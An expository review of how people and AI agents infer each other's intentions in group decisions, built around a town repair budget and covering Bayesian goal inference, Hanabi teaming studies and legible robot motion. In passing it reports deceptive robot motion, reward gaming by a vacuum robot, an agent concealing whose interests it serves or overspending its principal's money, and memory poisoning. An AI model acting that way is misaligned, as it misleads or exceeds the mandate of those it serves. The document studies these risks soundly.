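# Collective decisions by people and AI agents when intentions are hard to read

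## What people and agents need to know about each other to decide together

A collective decision is a choice that commits a whole group, such as a committee's budget or a jury's verdict. Software has begun to take part in such decisions as well as inform them. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions or makes proposals to pursue a goal. Most agents in recent experiments run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text to produce language. In a mixed group, at least one person and at least one agent take part in the decision. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay on the technical and ethical problems of such groups, gives examples that range from robots working beside people in industry to software that coordinates care for patients who have several doctors.

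In a group of people and AI agents, the people often cannot tell what an agent is trying to achieve, and the agent may misjudge their aims just as badly. How much this matters depends on how the group makes decisions.

### A town's repair budget

Suppose a town has £900,000 for repairs and needs to fix a bridge (£500,000), the drains by the river (£400,000) and a school roof (£300,000). It can pay for any two. Five participants have to choose which two: the town treasurer, a head teacher, a shopkeeper whose customers cross the bridge, and two agents. One agent plans maintenance for the council. The other acts for a landlord who owns flats by the river and never comes to meetings. The landlord is that agent's principal, the person it acts for.

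An intention is the outcome a participant is working towards, together with the plan it has settled on. The head teacher wants a dry school and plans to get it by supporting the bridge repair in exchange. When we say an agent "intends to fix the bridge first", we are predicting what it will propose, not claiming that it is conscious. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, also separates what a machine observably does from the intention people attribute to it. An intention is opaque when the other participants cannot reliably infer it from behaviour, words or records.

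If all five accept the bridge and the roof, they have reached consensus, whatever their private reasons. In a compromise, participants still want different things and each gives something up. For example, they might settle on a cheaper bridge repair with a longer closure (£450,000), most of the drains (£350,000) and a patch on the roof (£100,000). If everyone accepts this, it is also a consensus, even though the shopkeeper would still prefer the short closure.

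The disagreement outcome is what each participant gets if the group reaches no agreement. If unspent money goes back to the county in March, the school's leak goes unrepaired and the shopkeeper loses trade. The landlord can afford to mend the drains himself, so his agent can wait longer than anyone else.

### Four ways to decide

The group could reach a decision by gradual adjustment. Each participant posts a proposed split, looks at the others' proposals, and revises until the splits stop changing. Many conventions arise this way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of which side of the road people drive on, which emerged in practice before the law fixed it. To adjust, a participant needs to predict fairly well what the others will do next, but often does not need to know why.

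Counting votes requires only the ballots, but voters also need to know what the others are likely to support. They need to know whether the ballots reflect independent judgements too, because two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

In bargaining, participants trade offers. Each needs to know what the others would accept, which depends on what the others would get without a deal and on how much they value each option. Often only they know this. A head teacher who wrongly believes the landlord's agent is desperate for a deal will hold out too long.

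In an argument, participants give reasons to try to change what the others believe or want. They need to know what the others want and whether the reasons the others give are the ones that led to their decisions, because refuting a reason that played no part in a decision does not change it.

Groups often combine these methods, and putting more effort into one can reduce the effort another requires. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, says some voting rules have attractive mathematical properties but are hard even for experts to explain. Her group explored whether agents could reach a good outcome with a very simple rule if they first deliberated in a well-structured way. She calls the work on consensus preliminary, and her group has not deployed any tools.

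### What a misreading costs

Participants can make choices that leave them all worse off even when their interests don't conflict. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One strictly prefers problem C and would like to work together. The other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know the first one's preference, he may pick D, and both end up worse off than if they had worked on C together.

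Larson says in the AIhub interview that parties with similar interests who get each other's intentions slightly wrong can end up with a very bad outcome. She illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, which fits less well because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a single round, then, even reading the other player's intentions perfectly does not help.

Knowing each other's preferences is sometimes not enough. In the game Stag Hunt, as Dafoe and colleagues set it out, two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and one who goes for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both know that they do best if both choose the stag. If one hunter thinks the other will choose the stag with probability *p*, his own average payoff from choosing it is *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is above 0 only when *p* is above 6/11, or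 about 55%. A hunter less confident than that goes for the hare, even though he knows exactly what the other wants, because he doesn't know what the other plans to do. An announcement can tell him, since a hunter who has persuaded the other that he will go for the stag has every reason to do so. Talk helps less when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and a driver who hears "I'm not turning" can always pretend not to have heard it.

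To decide together, people and agents usually need to understand what the others know, want and believe, including what they believe about each other. The ability to attribute such states and predict behaviour from them is called theory of mind. Dafoe and colleagues grant that, in principle, it would be enough to know each other's strategies, meaning how each participant will respond to every possible move. They explain that this is rarely possible because most games have far too many strategies to search, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and participants may have reasons to misrepresent theirs.

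Reasoning more deeply about each other does not always lead to better outcomes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, two players who reason deeply enough will work backwards from the end and defect from the first round, while players who reason less deeply can still cooperate in some rounds.

### Why the difficulty runs both ways

People read one another partly by asking what they would do in the other's place. This works badly with an agent, but people still treat machines socially. Yasseri and colleagues review decades of work in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even though they knew they were dealing with computers. Names, voices and first-person speech strengthen this habit. The shopkeeper has no model of the maintenance agent, so she uses her model of people instead.

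When people and agents converse well, they can fail to notice that they don't understand each other. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding.

The agent's model of people is statistical, drawn from patterns in what many people have written or done. It fits a given person only as far as she resembles the others. *Multi-Agent Systems* describes a driver-assist system that detects a traffic jam on a route past a pharmacy. The system has no information about whether the driver wants to stop there today, so it cannot tell a useful warning from a pointless interruption. People also pursue several plans at once, mix up their steps and do things that serve no plan. Collecting more data helps on average, but an update that raises a system's overall accuracy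 may worsen its predictions for some of the people who had come to trust it.

Asking people what they want solves only part of the problem. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully state their preferences on broad matters, and note that people may not be consciously aware of some of them.

LLMs have done well on tests of theory of mind, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that the results shift with the wording of the task. An LLM-based agent may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. Doing so is harder in a group, where the maintenance agent has to track whose belief is whose, what evidence supports each attribution and whether it is still current, since the treasurer, for example, may have changed her mind.

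### Goal, plan and whose interests

The treasurer may misunderstand the maintenance agent's goal, assuming that it tries to keep the town safe when its designers set it to minimise spending over ten years. She may know the goal but not the plan, and back the bridge work without realising that the agent's schedule closes the bridge all summer. Or she may know both but not whose interests the agent serves. If the engineering firm that supplies the agent also bids for bridge work, a proposal to start with the bridge might be sound but would still deserve a second look.

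These gaps need different remedies. Behaviour can reveal a goal if it is legible, meaning that an observer can infer the goal from it quickly and correctly. A published schedule reveals a plan. The treasurer cannot learn about the engineering firm from either, because an agent that favours its supplier and one that favours the town may make identical proposals until the supplier's interests conflict with the town's.

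When people don't know what an agent intends, they guess, and their guesses can be unkind. *Leveraging Social Interactions in Human-Agent Decision-making* (Jeong, 2021) describes an earlier study in which people worked on a design task with a robot that did not express its priorities or negotiate over them. Participants often lost trust in the robot, became reluctant to take its recommendations and concluded that it was dismissing them. One thought that the robot made the better decisions but still did not want to work with it again. Jeong reports these observations without figures, but they show that a person can judge an agent competent and still reject it over an intention it may never have had.

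Telling people whom an agent serves may do little to change how they treat it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 participants split 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, others that they acted on behalf of a person. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "Human". The gap was £0.160 a round when the AI players were described as independent and £0.148 when they were described as delegates. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, although a modest effect remains possible. Every player was actually a person, so the experiment tested responses to a description, without any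 real agent's behaviour to read.

### From team players to mixed groups

Even before language models, flight management systems on commercial jets could leave pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In 2004, researchers in human factors and computing cited that experience in a list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player."

The ten challenges are based on what people do when they work together. People agree, often tacitly, to pursue the joint task and to warn the others if they drop out. They stay predictable, let others redirect them and maintain a stock of shared knowledge. The first four challenges require an agent to enter such an agreement, hold adequate models of the other participants' intentions and actions, behave predictably and accept direction. For the next three, which concern intentions most directly, the agent must make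 its own status and intentions obvious, interpret the signals by which others show theirs, and negotiate goals when the situation changes. The last three require it to keep plans open to revision, help direct everyone's attention and limit the effort spent on coordination.

The challenges conflict with each other. For example, an agent that reported every change in its plans would meet the fifth challenge but fail the ninth and tenth. The researchers also noted that an agent that adapts to its user may become harder for that user to predict.

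Their list assumed at least some alignment of goals. According to *Multi-Agent Systems*, early computational models of collaboration went further and made a shared overarching goal part of the definition. A self-driving car shares no such goal with the pedestrians around it but still has to coordinate with them. The research programme on human-agent collectives, set out in 2014, covered these looser groups, in which people and agents with their own aims form teams, act and disband, and control passes back and forth. In its leading example, disaster response, agents draft a plan, rescuers amend it, and the agents replan, repeating the cycle until the participants agree. Its research questions were how to share control flexibly, form short-lived teams, design incentives and keep a record that lets others check who decided what.

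In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings later acknowledged that their own framework did not address the ethics of tracking people or reducing their autonomy, or how to manage failures. They also criticised wider research on human-agent interaction for tending to ignore the competing interests of the people and organisations involved. This omission matters for the study of intentions because participants with competing interests have a reason to hide what they intend.

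Mirsky and colleagues wrote their 2026 report for the research community around AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Using a personal assistant that runs someone's calendar as their example, they name five challenges:

- understanding people, including what they leave unsaid
- managing authority and commitments, so that the assistant may move a routine appointment but asks before it cancels an important one
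- conveying disagreements and explanations
- handling strategic influence and deception, by the assistant or by those it deals with
- learning in both directions, so that the person also learns when to rely on the assistant

Under the third heading, Mirsky and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. The repair budget could produce all four. Whether the bridge will carry lorries for another five years is a question of fact, which calls for inquiry. Choosing between one long closure and two short ones is a question of plans, which calls for deliberation. If the head teacher wants the roof repaired first and the landlord wants the drains done first, their interests conflict and they may have to negotiate. Whether the town owes more to children than to traders is a question of value, on which people may legitimately disagree permanently. Mirsky and colleagues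 would rather keep such differences visible than force an artificial consensus, since a single combined recommendation can hide whose priorities it follows. They also object to running every exchange as a fixed number of debate rounds, and prefer argument protocols with rules that suit the purpose of the conversation.

The classification helps a group only if its members can tell which kind of disagreement they are having, and for that they need to know each other's intentions. If the maintenance agent opposes the roof work, it may have a different estimate of the leak or a different goal. If the group mistakes a difference in goals for a difference in estimates, people will inspect the roof without settling the disagreement. The opposite mistake is worse because it can lead the group to compromise on a factual question, and splitting the difference between two estimates of what a bridge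 can carry doesn't make anyone safer.

### How direct the evidence is

Few experiments vary how readable an agent's intentions are in a group where people and agents decide together, so much of the evidence is indirect. Yasseri and colleagues observe that much of the literature concerns one person and one system. In one study they describe, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma faced a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots drew more cooperation than people did, until players learned that they were facing a bot. This design separates the effect of the bot's behaviour from that of its label, but it provides little evidence about groups. It also varied what players thought their partner was, rather than how clearly they could see what the partner wanted. The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues involved a group but no agents.

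*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) includes a laboratory experiment with mixed groups, in which 240 people and 240 LLM-driven players made choices over 40 rounds. They were divided into 24 rooms of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many or which ones, and the researchers did not tell the agents that people were taking part. The experiment can show how a group's behaviour varies with the number of agents in it while everyone's intentions stay equally hard to read. That comparison needs care because the rooms with more people filled first, so a room's make-up was tied to when its participants arrived.

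## How people infer an agent's intention from its behaviour

At one meeting after another, the council's maintenance agent proposes to delay the school roof. The treasurer can think of two explanations. The agent may be protecting the town's reserves, or it may favour the bridge, which competes with the roof for money. Bayes' rule describes how she should weigh them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

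P(goal) is the prior, the probability an observer assigned to a goal before she saw the agent act. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. She multiplies the two for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.8 that the agent is protecting the reserves and 0.2 that it favours the bridge. She thinks an agent favouring the bridge would propose this delay at nine meetings in ten, and one protecting the reserves at only three in ten, since there are other ways to save money. After one proposal, the probability that the agent favours the bridge rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. Each proposal triples the odds that it favours the bridge, because 0.9 is three times 0.3, so a second raises the probability to 0.69 and a third to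 0.87.

Meetings without such a proposal are evidence too. Under her assumptions, they happen seven times in ten if the agent protects reserves and once in ten if it favours the bridge, so one such meeting after two proposals should lower her probability that it favours the bridge from 0.69 to 0.24. If she remembers only the proposals, she will become far too sure that it favours the bridge.

The calculation also counts every proposal as new evidence. A colleague who makes the same proposal in March and again in April has probably thought about it twice, but an agent that runs the same program on the same accounts may only have repeated a computation. In that case, the second proposal adds no evidence and she should stay at 0.43.

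If two goals make the same behaviour equally likely, observing it doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose an agent protecting reserves would also propose the delay at nine meetings in ten. The likelihoods cancel, so the probability of the bridge explanation stays at 0.2 however many times the agent proposes the delay. The treasurer needs a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. She could ask for a plan that saves £500,000, the amount that delaying the bridge would save. An agent that only protects reserves would often suggest the delay, while one that favours the bridge would look for the money elsewhere.

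### Wrong priors, wrong likelihoods

The treasurer's list of possible goals, and the prior she gives each, come mostly from her experience of people. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue that people make sense of AI systems through anthropomorphism, attributing to them mental states that they do not have. After the third proposal the shopkeeper may suspect stubbornness, or a grudge against the head teacher. Those are reasonable guesses about a colleague, but the goal the designers set, to minimise spending over ten years, may not be on her list. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent does, and the probability it should have had is divided among the goals on the list. Something like this may have happened to the people in Jeong's account who decided that a silent robot was dismissing them.

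Yin and colleagues' argument draws on a 2024 experiment in which people worked with LLM-driven agents. By their account, giving the agent a theory of mind did not significantly change team performance, but improving people's understanding of the agent did matter. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and participants reported a heavier workload. Yin and colleagues suggest that pretending an AI system has a theory of mind may get in the way of collaboration. Given the heavier workload, another possible explanation is that reading and answering messages takes time.

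An observer who knows which goals an agent might have can still misjudge how likely each goal is to produce a given behaviour. People generally expect others to pursue a goal efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action, but observers differ about what counts as efficient for a machine. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, asked five people without technical training how HERB, a two-armed robot, would reach for one of two objects that stood close together. Each described a different movement. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it took a direct path. Another expected the robot to be more careful than a person, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth thought it would grasp from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the other object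 as a prop.

The maintenance agent is harder to picture than a robot arm. If its cost formula assigns a low cost to a closed classroom, delaying the roof may appear to be the best saving at nearly every meeting. In that case, the treasurer's figure of 0.3 was wrong, and so was the 0.69 she calculated from it.

When several agents act at once, the treasurer may not know which one's behaviour she is seeing. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and machines, mentions diagnostic blind spots that arise when a clinical team misjudges which person or machine made which judgement. Not knowing which agent acted can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose the landlord's agent proposes delaying the roof at eight meetings in ten, whatever the maintenance agent does, and the minutes record only that at least one agent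 proposed the delay. That entry would appear 86% of the time if the maintenance agent protects reserves and 98% of the time if it favours the bridge. It would raise the treasurer's probability that the maintenance agent favours the bridge from 0.2 to only 0.22, whereas a proposal recorded under that agent's name would raise it to 0.43. The agents may also be responding to each other. If the maintenance agent backs the delay in return for support on another item, its proposal is very weak evidence of its goal.

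### Conventions that people never learned

Some agents acquire habits that an observer cannot interpret using general knowledge about people or machines. Researchers have studied these habits mainly through Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, the partners try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other's hand but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The final score runs from 0 to 25. A hint conveys little directly, so the partner has to ask why the player gave that hint at that moment.

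Many Hanabi agents learned the game by playing with copies of themselves, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. Two copies can settle on any code that works. Some agents, for example, use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, and a person would have to watch many games to work that out. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, reported that learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

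*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected average scores from earlier work for an experiment. Test conditions varied, so only large differences between the scores mean much.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA (learned) | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
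| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

SAD+AUX works well with unfamiliar agents but badly with people. Unlike the other agents, Intentional AI scores higher with people than with itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), it uses an explicit model of the human player and the communication conventions that people follow. The same paper reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which makes that average an unreliable benchmark.

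Siu and colleagues then compared two agents. Other-Play's designers had trained it to avoid private codes and to cooperate with partners it had never met. SmartBot followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. After every game they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents.

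Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play to score higher and to be the favourite. They found no significant difference in score, which in a group of 29 does not establish that the agents were equally good. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They liked and trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They were split only on mental workload, and their comments suggest that playing with Other-Play sometimes felt easy because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Another totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

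The 10 people who rated themselves as less experienced gave the two agents similar ratings, while the 19 who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play far lower than SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner they can't read. In Bayesian terms, experts have stronger prior beliefs about what a hint means, so a partner that uses hints differently misleads them more. Siu and colleagues also cite the scores, which correlated significantly with self-rated experience in games with SmartBot but not in games with Other-Play. This is weak evidence because the two correlations were close (0.25 and 0.19).

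People in these card games knew the agent's goal, because both players win or lose together, but they could not read its plan. In decisions about a town budget, the agent's goal is also in doubt, so the card games are an easier case in that respect.

The 2021 result concerns two agents that predate today's LLM-based ones. Several of the same researchers tested whether it held across more partners in a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They first had Hanabi agents play one another, 125 games for each pairing, and measured features of their play. They then had 241 people play with a selection of eight agents. The score a person and an agent reached together predicted the person's preferences only weakly. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked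 with other agents, and how often it made plainly good or plainly bad moves, such as discarding a card it already knew to be playable. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should steer agents away from moves that people would see as irrational. That fits the Bayesian account, in which a move that almost no helpful partner would make is strong evidence against the partner being helpful or competent.

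However, preference is an indirect measure of understanding, because a player may like a partner whose hints she misreads. To improve the measurement, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much people feel part of a team. In one of its three studies, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The learned agent had trained with the rule-based one, whose rules came from human play, so its training exposed it to human habits indirectly.

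### Making the goal easier to read

Designers can help people infer an agent's intention by making its behaviour easier to interpret. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define robot motion as legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly, correctly and confidently, and as predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. These properties can conflict. When two cups stand close together, a robot hand that reaches straight for one is moving predictably, but for most of the way an observer cannot tell which cup it is heading for.

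To plan a legible movement, the robot needs a model of the observer's inference. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect low-cost movements and regard costlier ones as exponentially less likely. Write V_G(x) for the lowest cost of getting from point x to goal G. For a hand that started at S and has reached Q, the model reduces to

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The difference in the exponent is how much the hand's movement so far has reduced the cost of reaching G. The observer therefore favours the goal towards which the hand has made the most progress.

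Suppose cost is distance in units of 10 cm. The cups stand side by side, 20 cm apart, and the hand starts 40 cm straight back from the point midway between them. It is reaching for the right-hand cup. After the hand has travelled 20 cm along the direct path, the formula gives that cup a 60% probability of being the target. If the hand instead swings out to a point 12 cm to the right and 16 cm forward of its start, it has also travelled 20 cm, but the probability is 70%. This detour makes the whole reach about 3 cm longer.

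Dragan and Srinivasa score a complete movement by averaging the probability of the true goal G* over its duration T, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

A program then adjusts the path step by step to raise the score. The final path swings further from the other cup than it needs to, much as an animator might exaggerate a movement, although nobody programmed the exaggeration.

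Besides taking a detour, a legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect. In some layouts, every further exaggeration also raises the legibility score, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. Real observers can no longer tell what the agent intends long before that, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far the path may depart from the expected one.

The first experiment tested the idea on 432 people recruited online. Some watched a video of a dot, the robot HERB or a person reaching for one of two targets, and stopped it when they thought they knew which. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, where random guessing would give about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 2% of the variation between participants. Other participants rated how well each movement matched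 what they had expected. The path meant to be predictable matched expectations better for the dot and the person but not for HERB, which led to the five interviews about how the robot would reach.

A second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, varied the limit on how much the dot's movement could be exaggerated. Moderate exaggeration helped, with a medium to large effect, but exaggeration beyond a certain point brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither target.

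Inferring a robot's goal sooner is useful only if people can act on that knowledge. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested the method in a physical task that a person and a robot did together, and reported better task performance and more trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the same mathematics to deception, so that a robot can calculate which movement will make an observer infer the wrong goal.

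### Legible teammates and signalling robots

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) extended the study of legibility from continuous motion to sequences of choices, and from onlookers to teammates. They rewarded an agent for legible actions, which are those an observer would attribute to its true objective. Each team was two simulated agents, with no people. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete its objectives, and a follower had to infer each one from the leader's moves. The leader moved as efficiently as it could in half the runs and legibly in the other half.

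In the first task, the pair had to collect six items of food from a grid, and both agents had to be present to pick up each one. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each kind of leader on each of seven grids. On five of the seven, teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps. On the other two, they saved about one step (38 against 39, and 54 against 55), which could be chance. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on the smaller grids, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest. Faria and colleagues call this improvement significant on every grid, but they report p = 0.08 for the smallest, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

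The second task was to catch seven prey that ran away. On a 10 × 10 grid, legible leaders cut the average from about 113 steps to 90. They gave no advantage on larger grids, where both kinds of team needed about 135 steps (15 × 15) and 315 steps (20 × 20), even though the follower still recognised the target sooner on the 15 × 15 grid. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader gives the prey time to cluster when it makes its intention clear.

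These simulated followers inferred goals by Bayes' rule, much like the observer assumed in the leader's planning method. People's expectations vary, as they did among HERB's observers, so the simulations show what legibility can achieve when the observer is close to ideal.

A robot can also signal its intention explicitly. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to do this: a strip of coloured lights, and a small humanoid robot mounted on top that spoke, pointed and turned its head. For example, a yellow light swept along the strip to signal a left turn, while the humanoid looked left, pointed and said "Turning left." The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 visitors at a Munich museum, where an operator triggered the signals. Participants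 then chose what the robot had meant from a list.

Across both settings, 77% recognised the turn from the humanoid and 33% from the lights. The figures were 85% and 39% for a request for attention, and 91% and 77% for an error. The lights did relatively well on errors, presumably because people already associate red with something going wrong. When the robot's way was blocked, 77% inferred an error from the red light, compared with 54% from the humanoid with speech and 28% from the humanoid without it. But a robot that asks someone to move an obstacle is also asking for attention, so whether the lights did better here depends on which answer counts as right.

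Recognition was worse in the museum, where an average of 35% of answers were correct, compared with 65% online. Those averages look low beside the figures for single messages, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Schreiter and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, distraction and varying viewing angles. The drop is also a reason for caution about the motion experiments, because their participants watched videos in which little else was happening.

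The museum robot's message, "Turning left", is an announcement. The robot had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment tested only whether people understood the message, not whether they should believe it. Whether to believe an announcement matters more when agents announce plans to people with competing interests.

### From movements to proposals and votes

The mathematics of legibility also applies to behaviour other than physical movement. Faria and colleagues apply it to discrete choices, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite other researchers who used the same approach to have robots word their requests clearly. A budget proposal can be legible in the same sense. After two proposals, the treasurer gives the bridge explanation a probability of 0.69. If the agent is really protecting reserves, it could show this by proposing to delay the bridge as well as the roof. If she thinks an agent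 protecting reserves would do that at two meetings in ten, and one favouring the bridge at two in a hundred, this proposal would lower her probability for the bridge explanation from 0.69 to 0.18.

A proposal that an agent exaggerates to make its goal clear might pass, and the town could end up with neither repair. By contrast, a hand that swings wide on its way to a cup only travels a few extra centimetres and leaves the cups where they were. The agent could show its goal with less risk by commenting on a hypothetical budget, but people would then be interpreting statements it can make at no risk to itself, instead of behaviour that has consequences.

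The motion experiments also gave observers advantages that a committee lacks. They could see both possible targets, while the treasurer has to think of the possible goals herself. They broadly agreed on what an efficient reach looks like, at least for a dot or a person. They also learned the answer within seconds, when the hand reached its target. The treasurer may never find out whether the agent favoured the bridge, so she can't correct her likelihoods for next time. An agent that did favour the bridge could also make itself look impartial, without giving anything up, by proposing to delay the bridge whenever it expected to lose the vote.

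The pursuit simulations do not show how much an agent loses by being legible when interests compete, because the prey kept their distance from all the hunters and did not try to work out which prey was the target. The legible leader lost its advantage even though no one exploited what it revealed. The landlord's agent, by contrast, faces people who would use any clue about how long it can hold out.

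An agent has even less room to make its goal clear when it votes. With three objects in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a path that leans either way suggests one of the other objects. A participant who must vote for two of three repairs has similarly few options. The maintenance agent can vote for the pair it wants, which may be the same pair under either goal, or it can make a point by voting against its own aim. If the ballot is secret, nobody can link the vote to the agent. None of the experiments with robots and Hanabi partners asked people to infer a goal from a proposal or a vote, so the case for legible voting is only mathematical. If the treasurer sets the agenda, she can take a more direct approach by putting forward a choice between delaying the bridge and drawing on the reserves, and recording how each agent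 votes.

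## How agents infer what people want and act for them

The landlord will have to accept whatever his agent agrees to at the budget meetings. He wants the drains repaired, but would he accept repairs to most of them for £350,000? Would he contribute his own money? The agent has to answer for him, using whatever evidence it has of what he wants.

Companies already sell agents for errands like this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists a service that disputes its customers' bills by phone and a Google feature that rings small businesses to ask about prices. According to the paper, a loyal agent protects its principal's private information, holds to his stated position under pressure and declines requests he did not authorise. It must also not be so defensive that it refuses to cooperate when he wants it to. Other agents advise or coach people who bargain for themselves. *Choose Your Agent*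 (2026) compares these roles with full delegation. The landlord has delegated, so if his agent misunderstands him, he may not find out until the town has decided.

### Instructions, interviews, choices and conversation

An instruction is the most direct evidence of what someone wants, but people leave things out because they can't foresee every situation. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. It can earn the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Similarly, an agent told to "get the drains repaired this year" could offer the town £100,000 of the landlord's money, which he would never have agreed to but did not think to forbid.

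An interview can fill some of the gaps, since the interviewer can ask about money. It still captures only what the questions cover and what the person thinks of at the time.

Past choices can reveal preferences that nobody stated. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would make the observed behaviour a good choice, but many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. If a landlord turned down every repair over £5,000 last year, he may hate spending money, or he may have been waiting for a loan. An agent that mistakes a temporary constraint for a lasting preference will keep refusing repairs after the loan arrives. The agent's record of past choices may also be false. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how an agent can tell a real change in someone's preferences from entries that an attacker has planted in its memory.

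When people correct an agent in conversation, it has to work out what each correction covers. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern a single action, a mistaken inference about the goal, a general preference or the limits of the help a person wants. If the landlord writes "Don't offer to pay for the culvert", he may be ruling out only that payment or any offer of his money. Some corrections concern things the agent's model leaves out. An agent that compares options only by cost and date cannot use his remark that one tenant is too frail to move out during the work.

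The maintenance agent also has to serve several people. If the treasurer answers its messages and the head teacher rarely does, it may come to treat the treasurer's view as the committee's. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose interpretations of what people say, while a separate, structured record stores the evidence, uncertainty and history behind each one. An entry such as "Treasurer, 3 March, by email: wants £50,000 kept in reserve" is easier to check and correct than "the committee is cautious". They present this as a promising direction but do not test whether it works.

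### Teaching as part of the decision

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches a person act as she normally would. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the two as players in one game. Both receive the person's reward as their payoff, but only she knows what that reward depends on. The agent starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down as it watches her. She has a reason to teach the agent because she benefits from what it does later, and the agent has a reason to learn. Asking and showing are moves in the game, and they are worth making when they lead to better decisions later.

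The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, without wanting any itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She first makes two items. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

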